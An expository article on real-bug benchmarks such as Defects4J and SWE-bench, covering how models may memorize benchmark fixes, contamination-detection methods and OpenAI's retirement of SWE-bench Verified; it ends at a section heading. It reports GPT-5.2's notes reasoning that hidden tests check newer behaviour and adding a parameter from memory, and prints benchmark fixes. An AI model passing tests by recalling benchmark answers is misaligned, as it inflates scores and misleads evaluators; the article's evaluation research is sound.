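# Real-bug benchmarks (Defects4J, BugsInPy, SWE-bench) when models may have memorized the fixes

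## What real-bug benchmarks are and how a model can know the answers

A real-bug benchmark is a set of bugs that arose in real software projects, each paired with the developers' fix. Researchers run a tool on the bugs and count how many it finds or fixes. When Defects4J, the most widely used of these benchmarks, came out in 2014, the tools were specialised programs for testing and debugging code. Now they are often large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn from huge collections of text and code.

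The bugs in these benchmarks come from open-source projects, so their fixes are public, and companies train language models on public code. A model that produces the right fix may have worked it out from the program in front of it, or it may have reproduced it from its training data. Researchers therefore need a way to test whether AI can find and fix bugs when the models may have memorized the fixes.

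### Building a benchmark from a project's history

Real-bug benchmarks are built from projects' version histories. An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, which records every accepted change (a commit) and lets anyone restore the code as it was before that change. On the hosting site GitHub, contributors usually bundle their commits into a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers discuss and then merge or reject. GitHub keeps bug reports and feature requests, called issues, in a separate list.

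To make a benchmark item, a researcher finds a commit or pull request that fixed a bug and takes the version just before it as the buggy program. The researcher also keeps the tests and the corrected code from the developers' change. The corrected code is the reference fix, often called the gold patch. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and checks the result. Tests that fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one show that the bug is real, and researchers can later use them to judge other fixes automatically.

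Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) released 357 such bugs from five Java programs as *Defects4J*. Real bugs are hard to extract and reproduce, so testing researchers had commonly used planted bugs instead, which a person, a rule or (more recently) a model puts into working code on purpose, in a known place. In *BugsInPy*, Widyasari, Sim and colleagues (2020) counted only 35 real bugs among the 81 in one popular older collection.

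Defects4J has since grown to 854 bugs from 17 Java projects, plus ten that no longer reproduce under newer versions of Java. The Closure compiler accounts for 174 of the 854. Each bug must have an entry in the project's issue list, a fix that developers made in a single commit to the source code (not to documentation or settings), and a test that fails every time. The maintainers also remove unrelated changes from each fix by hand, because developers often include cleanup or a new feature in the same commit. A user can fetch the buggy or the fixed version of any bug with one command.

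BugsInPy applies the same design to Python. It has 493 bugs from 17 projects, each with more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, and 169 of the bugs come from the data-analysis library pandas. Widyasari and colleagues had two people judge every candidate independently and discarded any on which they disagreed. This removed 66 of the first 796 commits because it was unclear that they fixed a bug in the source code, then another 235 because they might contain unrelated changes. The team estimated that the work took 831 hours. Unlike the Defects4J maintainers, they chose not to clean up mixed commits, because they wanted every version in the set to be one that had really existed. As a result, each BugsInPy reference fix matches, character for character, source code changes in a public repository.

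For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) replaced most of the manual work with filters. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed a test file, which left 11,407 candidates. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the candidates that installed and had at least one test that failed before the fix and passed after it, leaving 2,294 tasks. Some of these tasks are feature requests rather than bugs.

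The larger change in SWE-bench is that the model receives the text of the issue, averaging 195 words, and the whole codebase, averaging 438,000 lines. It has to return a change to the code. A grading program then resets the project to its state before the fix, adds the developers' tests, applies the model's change and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if all the tests that used to fail now pass and all the tests that used to pass still do. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, had a resolution rate (the share of tasks solved) of 1.96%.

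Flaws in the benchmark accounted for part of that low figure. In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn had filed an issue reporting that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass the test, the function had to emit a deprecation warning with particular wording, which the developers had settled on in their own discussion and which did not appear in the issue, so a model could hardly pass by skill. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and SWE-bench's builders repaired the benchmark. They had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and the team dropped it if any of them found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks drawn from the remainder. OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of it, against 16% of the original set.

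### One task from issue to tests

SWE-bench takes 850 of its 2,294 tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. One of them, django__django-11099, involves how Django checks new usernames. Django checks each one against a regular expression, a pattern that describes which strings are acceptable. The pattern was `^[\w.@+-]+$`, where `^` marks the start of the string, the bracket lists the permitted characters and `$` marks the end.

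Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported that Django would accept a username ending in an invisible line break, because `$` in a Python regular expression also matches just before a line break at the end of a string. Grosse suggested using `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` instead, since `\Z` matches only at the very end, and named the module that holds the two patterns to change.

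The model gets that report and the Django code from before the fix, but not the tests. The reference fix changes two lines in one file, replacing `$` with `\Z` in each. It leaves `^` unchanged because a developer confirmed in the discussion under the report that `^` and `\A` behave identically here.

The grading uses Django's own test file, which lists usernames that the two validators must reject. Each list includes "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. The test fails on the old code, which accepts that name, and passes on the corrected code, which raises an error. The file also tests Django's password rules, so a change that broke those could fail the task. The grading doesn't compare the model's change with the reference fix, so Grosse's own version, with `\A` at the front, would also pass.

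### Detection, localization and repair

Work on a bug divides into three tasks. Detection is finding a bug that nobody has reported. Localization is finding the file, function or line responsible for a known failure. Repair is writing the change that corrects the bug.

In the Django task, a user had already detected the bug, done most of the localization, and offered a working repair. Few bug reports contain that much, but in real-bug benchmarks as researchers normally run them, someone has detected the bug before the model starts.

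| Benchmark | What the tool starts with | Detection | Localization | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | Buggy version and a failing test | Already done | Tested in localization studies | Tested in repair studies |
| BugsInPy | Buggy version and a failing test | Already done | Tested in localization studies | Tested in repair studies |
| SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified | Code before the fix and the issue text; tests hidden | Already done | Needed, but not scored separately | Tested |

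Defects4J is a partial exception because it includes a script that measures how many of its bugs an automatically generated set of tests exposes, which is closer to detection. Repair studies do not use Defects4J that way, because their tools start from a test that already fails.

A SWE-bench score depends partly on localization, or finding the code that needs to change. In an experiment by Jimenez and colleagues, Claude 2 resolved about 2% of the tasks when a simple search program chose which files to show it, and 4.8% when the researchers showed it exactly the files that the reference fix edits. It resolved 5.9% when they also hid everything in those files except the lines to be edited and 15 lines either side. Telling the model where to look therefore nearly tripled its score without making it better at writing fixes. Claude 2 was weak by present standards, and a current model that can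 search the code for itself may gain less from such help.

A failing test is a stronger hint than it appears, because developers usually write it after they understand the fault. In *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair*, Just, Parnin and colleagues (2018) recovered the failing examples that users had supplied in the original reports of 100 Defects4J bugs. Developers had adopted only 20% of these unchanged, and usually wrote a more specific test instead. For the bug Lang-6, where the fix replaces one variable name with another, the user gave one failing input and the developer's test has four. Repair tools produced fewer correct fixes and took longer with the users' examples than with the developers' tests.

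In *Revisiting Defects4J for Fault Localization in Diverse Development Scenarios*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues dated 1,655 of the failing tests in Defects4J and found that developers had added or modified 77% of them after the bug was reported. When the team ran standard localization tools on the code and tests as they stood before the report, accuracy dropped by as much as 90% on one ranking measure. Those tools rank lines by which tests execute them, so they depend on good tests more than a language model does. But anyone looking for an unreported bug also has to work without the test that would expose it, because nobody has written it yet.

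A researcher can turn any of these benchmarks into a detection test by giving a model the buggy version without the bug report or the failing test and asking what is wrong with the code. The reference fix is then the answer key, but it is incomplete because a large program will contain other bugs that nobody has listed.

### How a fix reaches the training data

The broadest route into training data is a snapshot of the repository. People who collect code for training copy repositories as they stand on some date, and every copy of Django made after the repair contains `\Z` in place of `$`, with nothing to mark the line as a correction.

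To estimate how common this exposure is, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, checked whether each benchmark's repositories were in The Stack, a public collection of source code that several model developers report training on. Its first version held 80% of the Defects4J repositories, 94.1% of those in BugsInPy and 83.3% of those in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. In a later version, which excluded code whose owners had objected, the BugsInPy share fell to 64.7% and the other two were unchanged. The figure for GitBug-Java, a newer benchmark designed to limit leakage, was 38.9%. These are shares of repositories, not fixes, so a fix made after the code was collected would be wrongly counted as present. A recently published benchmark may also contain older fixes that models have seen. SWE-bench appeared in 2023, but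 some of the fixes in its Lite subset date from 2017.

A model can also learn about a fix from release notes, which list what changed in each version, sometimes down to the name of a new option. In another Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which was added in Django 4.1 and which the issue text does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's working notes, reprinted in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), mention the parameter and date it to around Django 4.1 or 4.2.

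The discussion around an issue can also reveal the fix. The comments under Grosse's report explain which half of his suggestion the developers kept and why. Jimenez and colleagues kept the answer out of the task text by cutting every comment dated later than the first commit of the fix, but the full page remains on the web for anyone assembling training data.

Copies of a fix give a model more chances to see it in training. Django's documentation site reproduces the corrected source file, and the Linux distribution Debian hosts the test file with its "trailingnewline" cases in a public archive. Many projects also contain code from other projects, so when Ramos and colleagues wanted unfamiliar code for comparison, they had to filter even repositories from 2024 for overlap with older ones.

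Finally, a model can learn the fixes from the published benchmark itself. SWE-bench distributes its tasks as a single downloadable file, where each record contains the issue text, the reference fix and the tests. This is probably the most damaging form of the data to train on, because it pairs each issue with its fix, while a repository snapshot has only the corrected code. Articles about the benchmark can also contain fixes. For example, OpenAI's 2026 post prints the complete fix for django__django-11099.

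### Contamination and memorization

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's bugs, fixes or discussions in a model's training data. Memorization is the model's ability to reproduce or use that specific content. Contamination makes memorization possible but doesn't prove it, since, as Ramos and colleagues point out, a fix may be one training example among billions. An agent (a model that can run commands as it works) may also look up the answer during the test, for example in later commits left in its copy of the repository. This is neither contamination nor memorization, because it doesn't require the model to have seen the answer in training.

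Training on a project can also have a milder effect. A model trained on Django will know its layout and conventions even if it retained nothing of a particular fix, and Ramos and colleagues expect this to improve its patches. They do not regard that as a flaw in itself, and a programmer who has spent years on Django has the same advantage. It becomes a problem when someone uses the score to predict how the model will perform on code it has never seen.

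The username bug is a clear case of memorization. When OpenAI had a test program ask Google's Gemini 3 Flash for the task by its identifier alone, the model returned both corrected lines exactly. It reproduced the bug report less accurately, giving the pattern that the developers eventually adopted instead of the slightly different one Grosse had proposed, as though it had mixed the fix into the report. Yet the real report also contains a working answer, so a competent model with no memory of Django would very likely pass. Showing that a model has memorized a fix therefore doesn't prove that memory raised its score.

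### Five proposals

Researchers and companies disagree about how to respond. Some would retire the old public bugs, as OpenAI did in February 2026 when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Others would keep them but filter out the tasks spoiled by leakage or bad tests, because they think the scores still track skill. SWE-bench's builders had already suggested in 2023 using fresh bugs, with fixes that developers published after the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing was added to its training data. Others prefer code that model developers could not have collected, either from private repositories or in tasks that experts write for the purpose. Still others would return to planted bugs, which researchers can make in any number and whose location they know from the start.

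Much of the disagreement is about two factual questions: how much of a model's score comes from memory, and whether remembering an old fix helps it find a bug that nobody has reported.

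## The case for retiring old public bugs: models can recite the fixes

The case for retiring the old benchmarks is that a score on them now depends partly on which fixes a model saw in training, and nobody outside the company that trained it can tell how much. The evidence built up between 2024 and early 2026. Researchers first found that some open models could predict Defects4J's corrected files suspiciously well. Others then found that commercial models could often name the file a SWE-bench fix would change without seeing any code. Later, OpenAI published examples of leading models producing details of the fixes from memory.

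### How familiar the corrected files are

Ramos and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2024. They found most of the Defects4J and BugsInPy repositories in The Stack, then tested how well nine models could predict the corrected files. They chose open models because one of their two tests needs the probability a model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word), which companies generally don't disclose.

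That test is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. A language model works through a text from left to right and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability. For a file of n tokens, the NLL is the average

NLL = −(1/n) × [ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was certain of every token would score zero, and more surprising text scores higher. On the corrected Defects4J files, Salesforce's codegen-multi scored 0.15, which is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86% each time. On Java code from 2024 repositories, which appeared after its training, it scored 0.85, equivalent to about 43%.

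The other test is 5-gram accuracy. The researchers gave a model the code up to some point in a file, let it continue, and checked whether its next five tokens matched the file exactly. They repeated this at evenly spaced points, and the accuracy is the share of points where all five tokens matched:

5-gram accuracy = points where all five tokens match ÷ points tested

Programs share so many common phrases that even unfamiliar code produces many matches. The nine models averaged 47% on the 2024 Java repositories and 48% on the Python ones, so a benchmark looks suspicious only if its average is well above that.

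| Model | 5-gram accuracy, Defects4J | 5-gram accuracy, 2024 Java code | NLL, Defects4J | NLL, 2024 Java code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codegen-multi 6B | 82% | 48% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 64% | 53% | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 41% | 0.53 | 1.03 |

Model families divide text into tokens differently, so the figures are best compared along a row, not down a column.

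Codegen-multi's output for bug 39 in Lang, a Java library of general-purpose utilities, illustrates the 82%. The buggy function replaces several strings in a text at once. Ramos and colleagues gave the model the corrected function up to where it starts estimating the length of the result, and the model wrote the next twelve lines exactly as the developers had. Those lines include an arbitrary assumption that each string will occur three times, and the developers' comment "assume 3 matches", which nobody could deduce from the code before it. They also include the fix, a check that skips missing entries in the lists of strings.

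The Lang example matters because the averages are weaker evidence that models memorized the fixes. A Defects4J fix usually changes only a few lines, so a model trained on only the buggy version of a file would still have seen most of the corrected version. The 2024 repositories may also be harder to predict than the benchmark projects for other reasons. A word-for-word completion that contains the correction is much harder to explain without memorization, and Ramos and colleagues report that several models' outputs matched patched files in this way.

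Ramos and colleagues found less evidence of memorization in Meta's Llama 3.1. The 70-billion-parameter version's NLL was only about 1.27 times as high on the newer GitBug-Java as on Defects4J, compared with 3.8 times for codegen-multi. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, against codegen-multi's one trillion, and the researchers suggest that models trained on so much data are less prone to memorize any particular file. They also judged BugsInPy relatively low-risk to use for now.

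That result supports little more than "less prone." Llama's NLL on Defects4J was still only half its NLL on the 2024 Java code, and its 5-gram accuracy was ten points higher on Defects4J. The 5-gram test can also miss memorized text. On a BugsInPy fix in the web framework FastAPI, Llama put a line break inside an otherwise correct phrase, which counted as a mismatch. Still, on its own, this study would support retiring Defects4J for certain models and would provide little evidence against the other benchmarks.

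### Naming the file without seeing the code

Most of the top-ranked models on SWE-bench are commercial, so outside researchers can't compute their NLL. Similarity between their patches and the reference fixes is also weak evidence of memorization, because any two working fixes for the same bug are likely to share a good deal of text. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) instead looked for a task that should be nearly impossible without memorization.

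The researchers gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and asked for the path of one file that needed changing. The models saw no code and no list of files. A SWE-bench Verified codebase has 764 Python files on average, so a random guess would almost never succeed. They counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file that the reference fix changes.

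OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of the 500 tasks, and the weakest of the ten models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right on 60%. Some issues reveal the answer by quoting a file path or an import statement, a line of code that names the module to load. Liang and colleagues identified 135 of these. On the other 365 tasks, o3 was still right on 71%, and the rest of the models on between 51% and 67%.

A model could do this in two ways. It might remember the particular issue and its fix, which Liang and colleagues call instance-specific memorization. Or it might know the project well enough to work out where such a fault would be. They call this repository-bias memorization, because a benchmark drawn from a dozen projects that models know unusually well will overstate how well they perform on other projects.

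One of their examples shows that knowing a project can be enough to identify the file that needs fixing. A scikit-learn user reported that `RidgeClassifierCV`, imported from `linear_model`, rejected a setting called `store_cv_values`. The file to change was `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`, which anyone who has worked on scikit-learn could name without having seen the issue or its fix. The filter would catch this case because the issue contains an import statement, but it would miss an issue that mentions only a distinctive class name.

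To separate the two kinds of memory, Liang and colleagues compared SWE-bench Verified with other sets of issues. The models' accuracy fell to between 57% and 71% on 200 tasks from the rest of SWE-bench. It fell again on 344 issues from Django, scikit-learn and the algebra library SymPy, all filed after the benchmark's tasks. The researchers took this decline within the same projects as a sign that models remember specific tasks. They then tested early issues from pandas and the machine-learning library PyTorch, which are not in SWE-bench but which model developers have almost certainly trained on. The models were right at most about 53% of the time on these issues, which the researchers took as evidence that models know some projects better than others.

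The paper's text and chart give different ranges, and the difference affects the interpretation. For newer issues from SWE-bench's own projects, the text gives an accuracy of 50% to 68% and the chart shows 43% to 59%. For pandas and PyTorch, which are outside SWE-bench, the text says "below 53%" and the chart shows 46% to 56%. With the text's figures, both kinds of memory seem to matter. With the chart's figures, models did no better on new issues from SWE-bench's projects than on issues from other projects, so familiarity with the project would explain little and most of the gap would be specific to the old tasks. In both sets of figures, accuracy is highest on SWE-bench Verified.

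Some of that lead may not come from memory. OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly because their descriptions were clear, and a clear description makes the right file easier to guess. The pandas and PyTorch issues were the earliest that Liang and colleagues could find. Projects reorganise their files as they grow, so a model trained on recent pandas code may give a path that did not exist when someone filed the issue. The models' accuracy also fell by up to 47 percentage points on issues from C# projects, but that comparison changes both the projects and the programming language.

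Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on two Claude models with different comparison sets. They used bugs from five popular Python projects in the BeetleBox collection, and issues from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark. The SWE-rebench issues were dated 2025, after the training cutoff they give for the models. Given only the issue text, the models named every file in the fix for about 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but for only 8% to 19% of tasks in the other sets.

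That measure exaggerates the difference, because naming every file is much harder when a fix changes several, and most SWE-bench Verified fixes change just one. When the researchers asked only for at least one correct file, the gap was smaller but still large, with the models succeeding about 72% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 44% on BeetleBox and 30% to 39% on SWE-rebench.

The gap between old and new issues almost closed when the models also received a list of the project's files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named at least one correct file for 84% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 87% of the SWE-rebench issues from January 2025, but only 74% of a smaller set from September. The list helped far more on the new issues than on the old ones, presumably because the model had already learned most of what was in the SWE-bench projects. Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the models had probably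 been trained on the benchmark's tasks. Their results fit at least as well with a model that has learned Django's file layout but has not memorized any particular fix.

### Writing the function from memory

Liang and colleagues also ran two tests that ask for code, and these come closer to the fix itself. In the first, the models had to reproduce the function that the developers had corrected. The researchers measured 5-gram overlap, the share of five-token sequences in the model's version that also appear in the developers' version:

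5-gram overlap = matching five-token sequences ÷ all five-token sequences in the output

The highest overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench tasks and 18.2% on the other benchmarks.

Most of that overlap comes from code that the fix did not change. Liang and colleagues compared eight models' functions with both the corrected version and the buggy one, and the two overlaps never differed by more than 6.2 percentage points on any benchmark. When a fix changes a line or two of a function, a model that has memorized the old version scores nearly as well as one that has memorized the new version. Ramos and colleagues had the same problem with whole files. The test shows that the models reproduce SWE-bench's code unusually well, but it is weaker evidence about whether they have memorized the fixes.

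In the second test, the models received the beginning of a passage of code from a SWE-bench Verified task and had to continue it. Depending on the model, the continuation matched the original word for word in 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks. An exact match is stronger evidence of memorization than a partial overlap, though models can predict some routine code without having memorized it. Every model matched the original in less than a third of the tasks, so this test does not suggest that models can recite the whole benchmark.

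### What was left for the best models to solve

In the six months before OpenAI's February 2026 post, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. The company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model. The tasks came from a set that the company had already paid developers to clean in 2024.

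In 49 of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they accepted only one way of writing the fix. A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, requires diagrams that use type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds). The developers wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails before the tests run.

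In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not specify. One SymPy task comes from a pull request that fixed three issues with the same function. The task description covers only one of them, a missing root in certain equations, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had assorted problems.

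The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, a news report on the announcement, applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. That figure covers only the tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500.

That is still enough to matter near the top of the rankings. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. Most of the room for improvement was therefore in tasks that a model could hardly solve through skill alone.

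### How flawed tests reward memory

Memorization makes little difference on a task that a competent model can solve anyway, such as the Django username bug. It makes the most difference when the tests require something the model cannot work out from the issue or the code, such as the name `get_annotation`. A model trained on later versions of Pylint may reproduce that name from memory, while an equally skilled model without that training could match it only by chance.

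OpenAI first saw signs of this in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, including the Django task with the unrequested `edit_only` parameter. The model's working notes dated the parameter and included reasoning that the code provided might be older and that hidden tests would check for the new behaviour. The model added the parameter because it had memorized Django's later history, which the issue's author could not have expected anyone to know.

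On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the entire improvement OpenAI set out to explain. But it would be wrong to attribute all 31 to memory. OpenAI published the working notes for only one of them and did not report how many of the others showed similar traces. A model that knows Django's style will also sometimes guess a name correctly, because programmers follow conventions.

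This is the best argument for retirement, because it doesn't require models to have memorized most of the benchmark. As models improve, they all solve the sound tasks, so the differences in their scores come increasingly from the flawed ones. A company that trains on more of Django's release notes can then overtake a rival whose model is just as good at fixing bugs. Scores would keep rising, but they would measure exposure to the projects' later history.

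### Getting models to produce the fixes

OpenAI built an automated test to find out how widespread the problem was. For every SWE-bench Verified task, GPT-5 questioned three other models: the chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out task-specific information, and it could reword its questions, change the other model's background instructions or write the opening words of its reply. After each turn, a separate model rated how much new, task-specific information had appeared, on a scale from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a further judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model it was questioning, and OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples they published.

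GPT-5 had the correct fixes when it questioned the model being tested, so it could have led the model to them, and 15 turns on each of 500 tasks gave it many chances. The judges meant to catch this were also language models. In OpenAI's defence, a probe for hidden knowledge has to be persistent, since a model may know a fix and not produce it when first asked. A model in an ordinary benchmark run gets no such coaxing, but it does get the full issue and the surrounding code, which may help it recall the fix better than GPT-5's hints did.

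Some of the published examples are much more convincing than others. The strongest is Gemini's answer on the username bug, because the prompt gave only the task's identifier, so Gemini could not have copied the corrected lines from it.

GPT-5.2's example concerns another Django task, in which the login code queried the database even when it had no username to look up. Given the identifier and part of the issue's title, neither of which mentioned passwords, the model named the right file and function and wrote the developers' new condition, which stops the login if either the username or the password is missing. It labelled this answer "approximate, from memory". OpenAI describes it as the exact reference fix, but the model put the condition in the wrong place. Some websites identify users by another field, such as an email address, and Django's function looks there when the username is empty.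 The developers' fix checks for a missing username after that step, while GPT-5.2's version checks before it and would reject users whose login arrives in the other field.

In the Claude Opus 4.5 example, GPT-5 asked about a change to the astronomy library Astropy that stopped an automatic conversion of certain data tables. Claude named the file and function and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But the developers' fix deletes those lines, and every copy of Astropy from shortly before the change contains them, so Claude could have learned them without ever seeing the fix. GPT-5 had also revealed in its question that the change involved a condition with a comment above it and was meant to stop the conversion. The answer shows that Claude remembers Astropy's code in detail, but it is only weak evidence that Claude remembers this fix.

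OpenAI ran the probe on all 500 tasks but published no overall rate. It reported only that every model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for "certain tasks", which could mean a handful or hundreds. If models had memorized only a few tasks, that would be a reason to delete those tasks, but several hundred would be a reason to abandon the benchmark. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) later gave a partial answer in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, where they found that each model they tested could recall specific content from the fix or the tests for more than 18% of the tasks.

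OpenAI also did not show how much memorization raised any model's score. It said it had found evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they saw in training, but it published no comparison of success rates. Checking whether successful patches match the reference fix would not provide that comparison. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that a model can arrive at the developers' patch by reasoning from the issue, and that it can also remember the idea of a fix and write it differently.

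### Dropping the tasks or the whole benchmark

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it asked other developers to do the same. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, for the time being. The same probe had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete reference fix word for word. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro as well.

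The Decoder noted that OpenAI might also have a strategic reason to discredit the benchmark, since contamination can make rivals' models, especially open-source ones, look better than they are. That motive is plausible, but OpenAI's first evidence was against its own model, and anyone can compare the published answers with the public fixes. The motive is more of a concern for what OpenAI left out, such as the overall rate, than for what it published.

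Anthropic responded differently to the same problem. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another set of coding tasks, the release notes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening SWE-bench Verified for tasks that showed signs of memorization and excluding them from the headline figures. On the evidence of the audit alone, that seems the more proportionate response. If 82 tasks have bad tests, evaluators can remove them, leaving far fewer unstated details for models to fill in from memory.

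The argument for going further than deleting tasks is that deletion permanently removes faulty tests but doesn't stop contamination from growing. Each new model may train on more copies of the old fixes, more articles about them and more published transcripts of other models solving the same tasks, so a list of clean tasks made for one model may be wrong for the next. Ramos and colleagues thought it would be nearly impossible to keep Defects4J out of future models' training data, because a widely used training set already included it. A company could filter its own data, but outsiders would have to trust that it had.

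## The case for keeping them: scores still track skill after filtering

Outsiders can do some of this filtering because the projects behind the benchmarks have public histories. If a fix was still in a project's code when a company gathered its training data, the model probably trained on it. If the developers had removed or rewritten that code by then, the model may not have seen it. An evaluator can sort a benchmark's tasks into exposed and clean groups and compare a model's scores on the two.

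BenchChecker, a program by Wu and colleagues, does this sorting. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading systems scored 5% to 12% lower on the clean tasks than on the full set. But the models ranked in almost the same order on the clean tasks as on the exposed ones, which matters more to anyone who wants to keep the old bugs.

### Testing whether a model trained on the project

BenchChecker needs only the text a model produces, so it works on commercial models whose token probabilities are secret. It first tests whether the model was trained on the project at all. A model was very likely trained on a project as popular as Django, but a company may leave out even popular code because of its licence.

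The program searches the repository for snippets that occur more than once, since models memorize repeated text more readily. These can be duplicated code blocks, repeated text such as licence notices, or words that often appear together. It picks one word in each snippet as the target and cuts the snippet off just before it. The target has to be rare in other projects, or the model could produce it from general programming knowledge. It also has to be hard to guess from the words before it, which Wu and colleagues measured with a small language model. They then gave the model under test the start of each snippet, collected many continuations, and counted a hit if any contained the target.

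Each of these conditions mattered in a trial on SWE-bench Verified's projects with StarCoder, an open model. The full method made no mistakes. Without the repeated snippets, it recognised only 43% of the projects that were in the training data. It wrongly flagged 49% of the projects that were not in the data when the targets could be common words, and 32% when they could be easy to guess.

A model will hit some targets by luck, so the program calculates how surprising the number of hits is. Suppose a model hits k targets in n probes, and would hit each one with probability P₀ if it had never seen the project. The chance of at least k lucky hits is

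p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i probes out of n. Take 20 probes, six hits and a chance rate of 0.08, which worked best for Python. Luck alone would produce 1.6 hits on average, and six or more only about 0.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.004), so the model has almost certainly seen the project's code. Four hits would give a p of 0.07, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

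The result depends heavily on the chance rate. Java code is more repetitive, and the best rate for it was about 0.2. At that rate, six or more hits in 20 would happen by luck about one time in five. For commercial models, Wu and colleagues estimated a separate rate for each model from repositories created after its training cutoff.

The formula also assumes that the probes are independent, but snippets from one project resemble each other. The program removes near-duplicates, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The program also gives more weight to hits on rarer, less guessable words.

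### Checking whether the fix was still there

The next check, BenchChecker, looks for the reference fix in the last version of the project before the model's training cutoff. It doesn't require running the model, but it relies on the assumption that companies collect fairly recent copies of code.

The program removes comments and formatting from the fix, finds the matching function in the later version, and compares the two line by line. A reworded line still counts as a match if a model trained to compare code rates it as similar enough. If the comparison is inconclusive, the program inserts the later version's code into the buggy code in place of the fix and runs the benchmark's tests. If they pass, the later version contains an equivalent fix.

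The Django username bug is easy to classify. The corrected patterns stayed in Django, so the task counts as exposed for any model with a later cutoff. A Defects4J bug in Jackson, a Java library for reading and writing data, is harder. Its fix added a check that rejects certain unsafe types of data, but the developers later moved that check into its own class and left behind only a call to it, and BenchChecker missed the fix. A "clean" task is therefore one whose fix BenchChecker can no longer detect in the project's code, though the model may still have seen it.

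### Trying the method on public training data

Nobody outside the companies can check BenchChecker's answers for commercial models, so Wu and colleagues tried it on The Stack v2, a public dataset with a cutoff of September 2023. Ramos and colleagues had counted the benchmark repositories in The Stack, but Wu and colleagues looked for the fixes themselves. They found 78.9% of the SWE-bench Verified fixes in the dataset, along with 71.8% of the Defects4J fixes and 67.0% of the BugsInPy fixes.

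The method had an AUC of around 0.9 on three open models and six benchmarks. The AUC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen exposed task higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Of the three models, only StarCoder2 provides a proper test, because its training data matches The Stack v2. StarCoder and CodeGen2 came out in May 2023, before the dataset's cutoff, so they can't have trained on exactly this data. For StarCoder2, the AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.945, and the program flagged 97.9% of the exposed tasks and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the clean ones. It did worse on Defects4J, missing about a quarter of the exposed tasks, largely because Java projects copy so much code from one another.

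Four older methods based on token probabilities did little better than guessing. One of them uses the average NLL, which Ramos and colleagues measured over whole files. A bug fix is often too small to affect this average. In one Astropy task from SWE-bench Verified, the fix replaces the value `1` with the variable `right` on a single line, and the older methods gave the code almost identical scores before and after the fix.

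The trial tested exposure, though, and a model can train on a fix without remembering it. The repository test flagged every project for every commercial model, so the split between exposed and clean tasks came entirely from the projects' histories and each model's cutoff date. When a company had not published a cutoff, Wu and colleagues assumed one three months before the model's release. Two models with the same cutoff get the same list of clean tasks, even if one remembers far more than the other.

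### How much the scores fall

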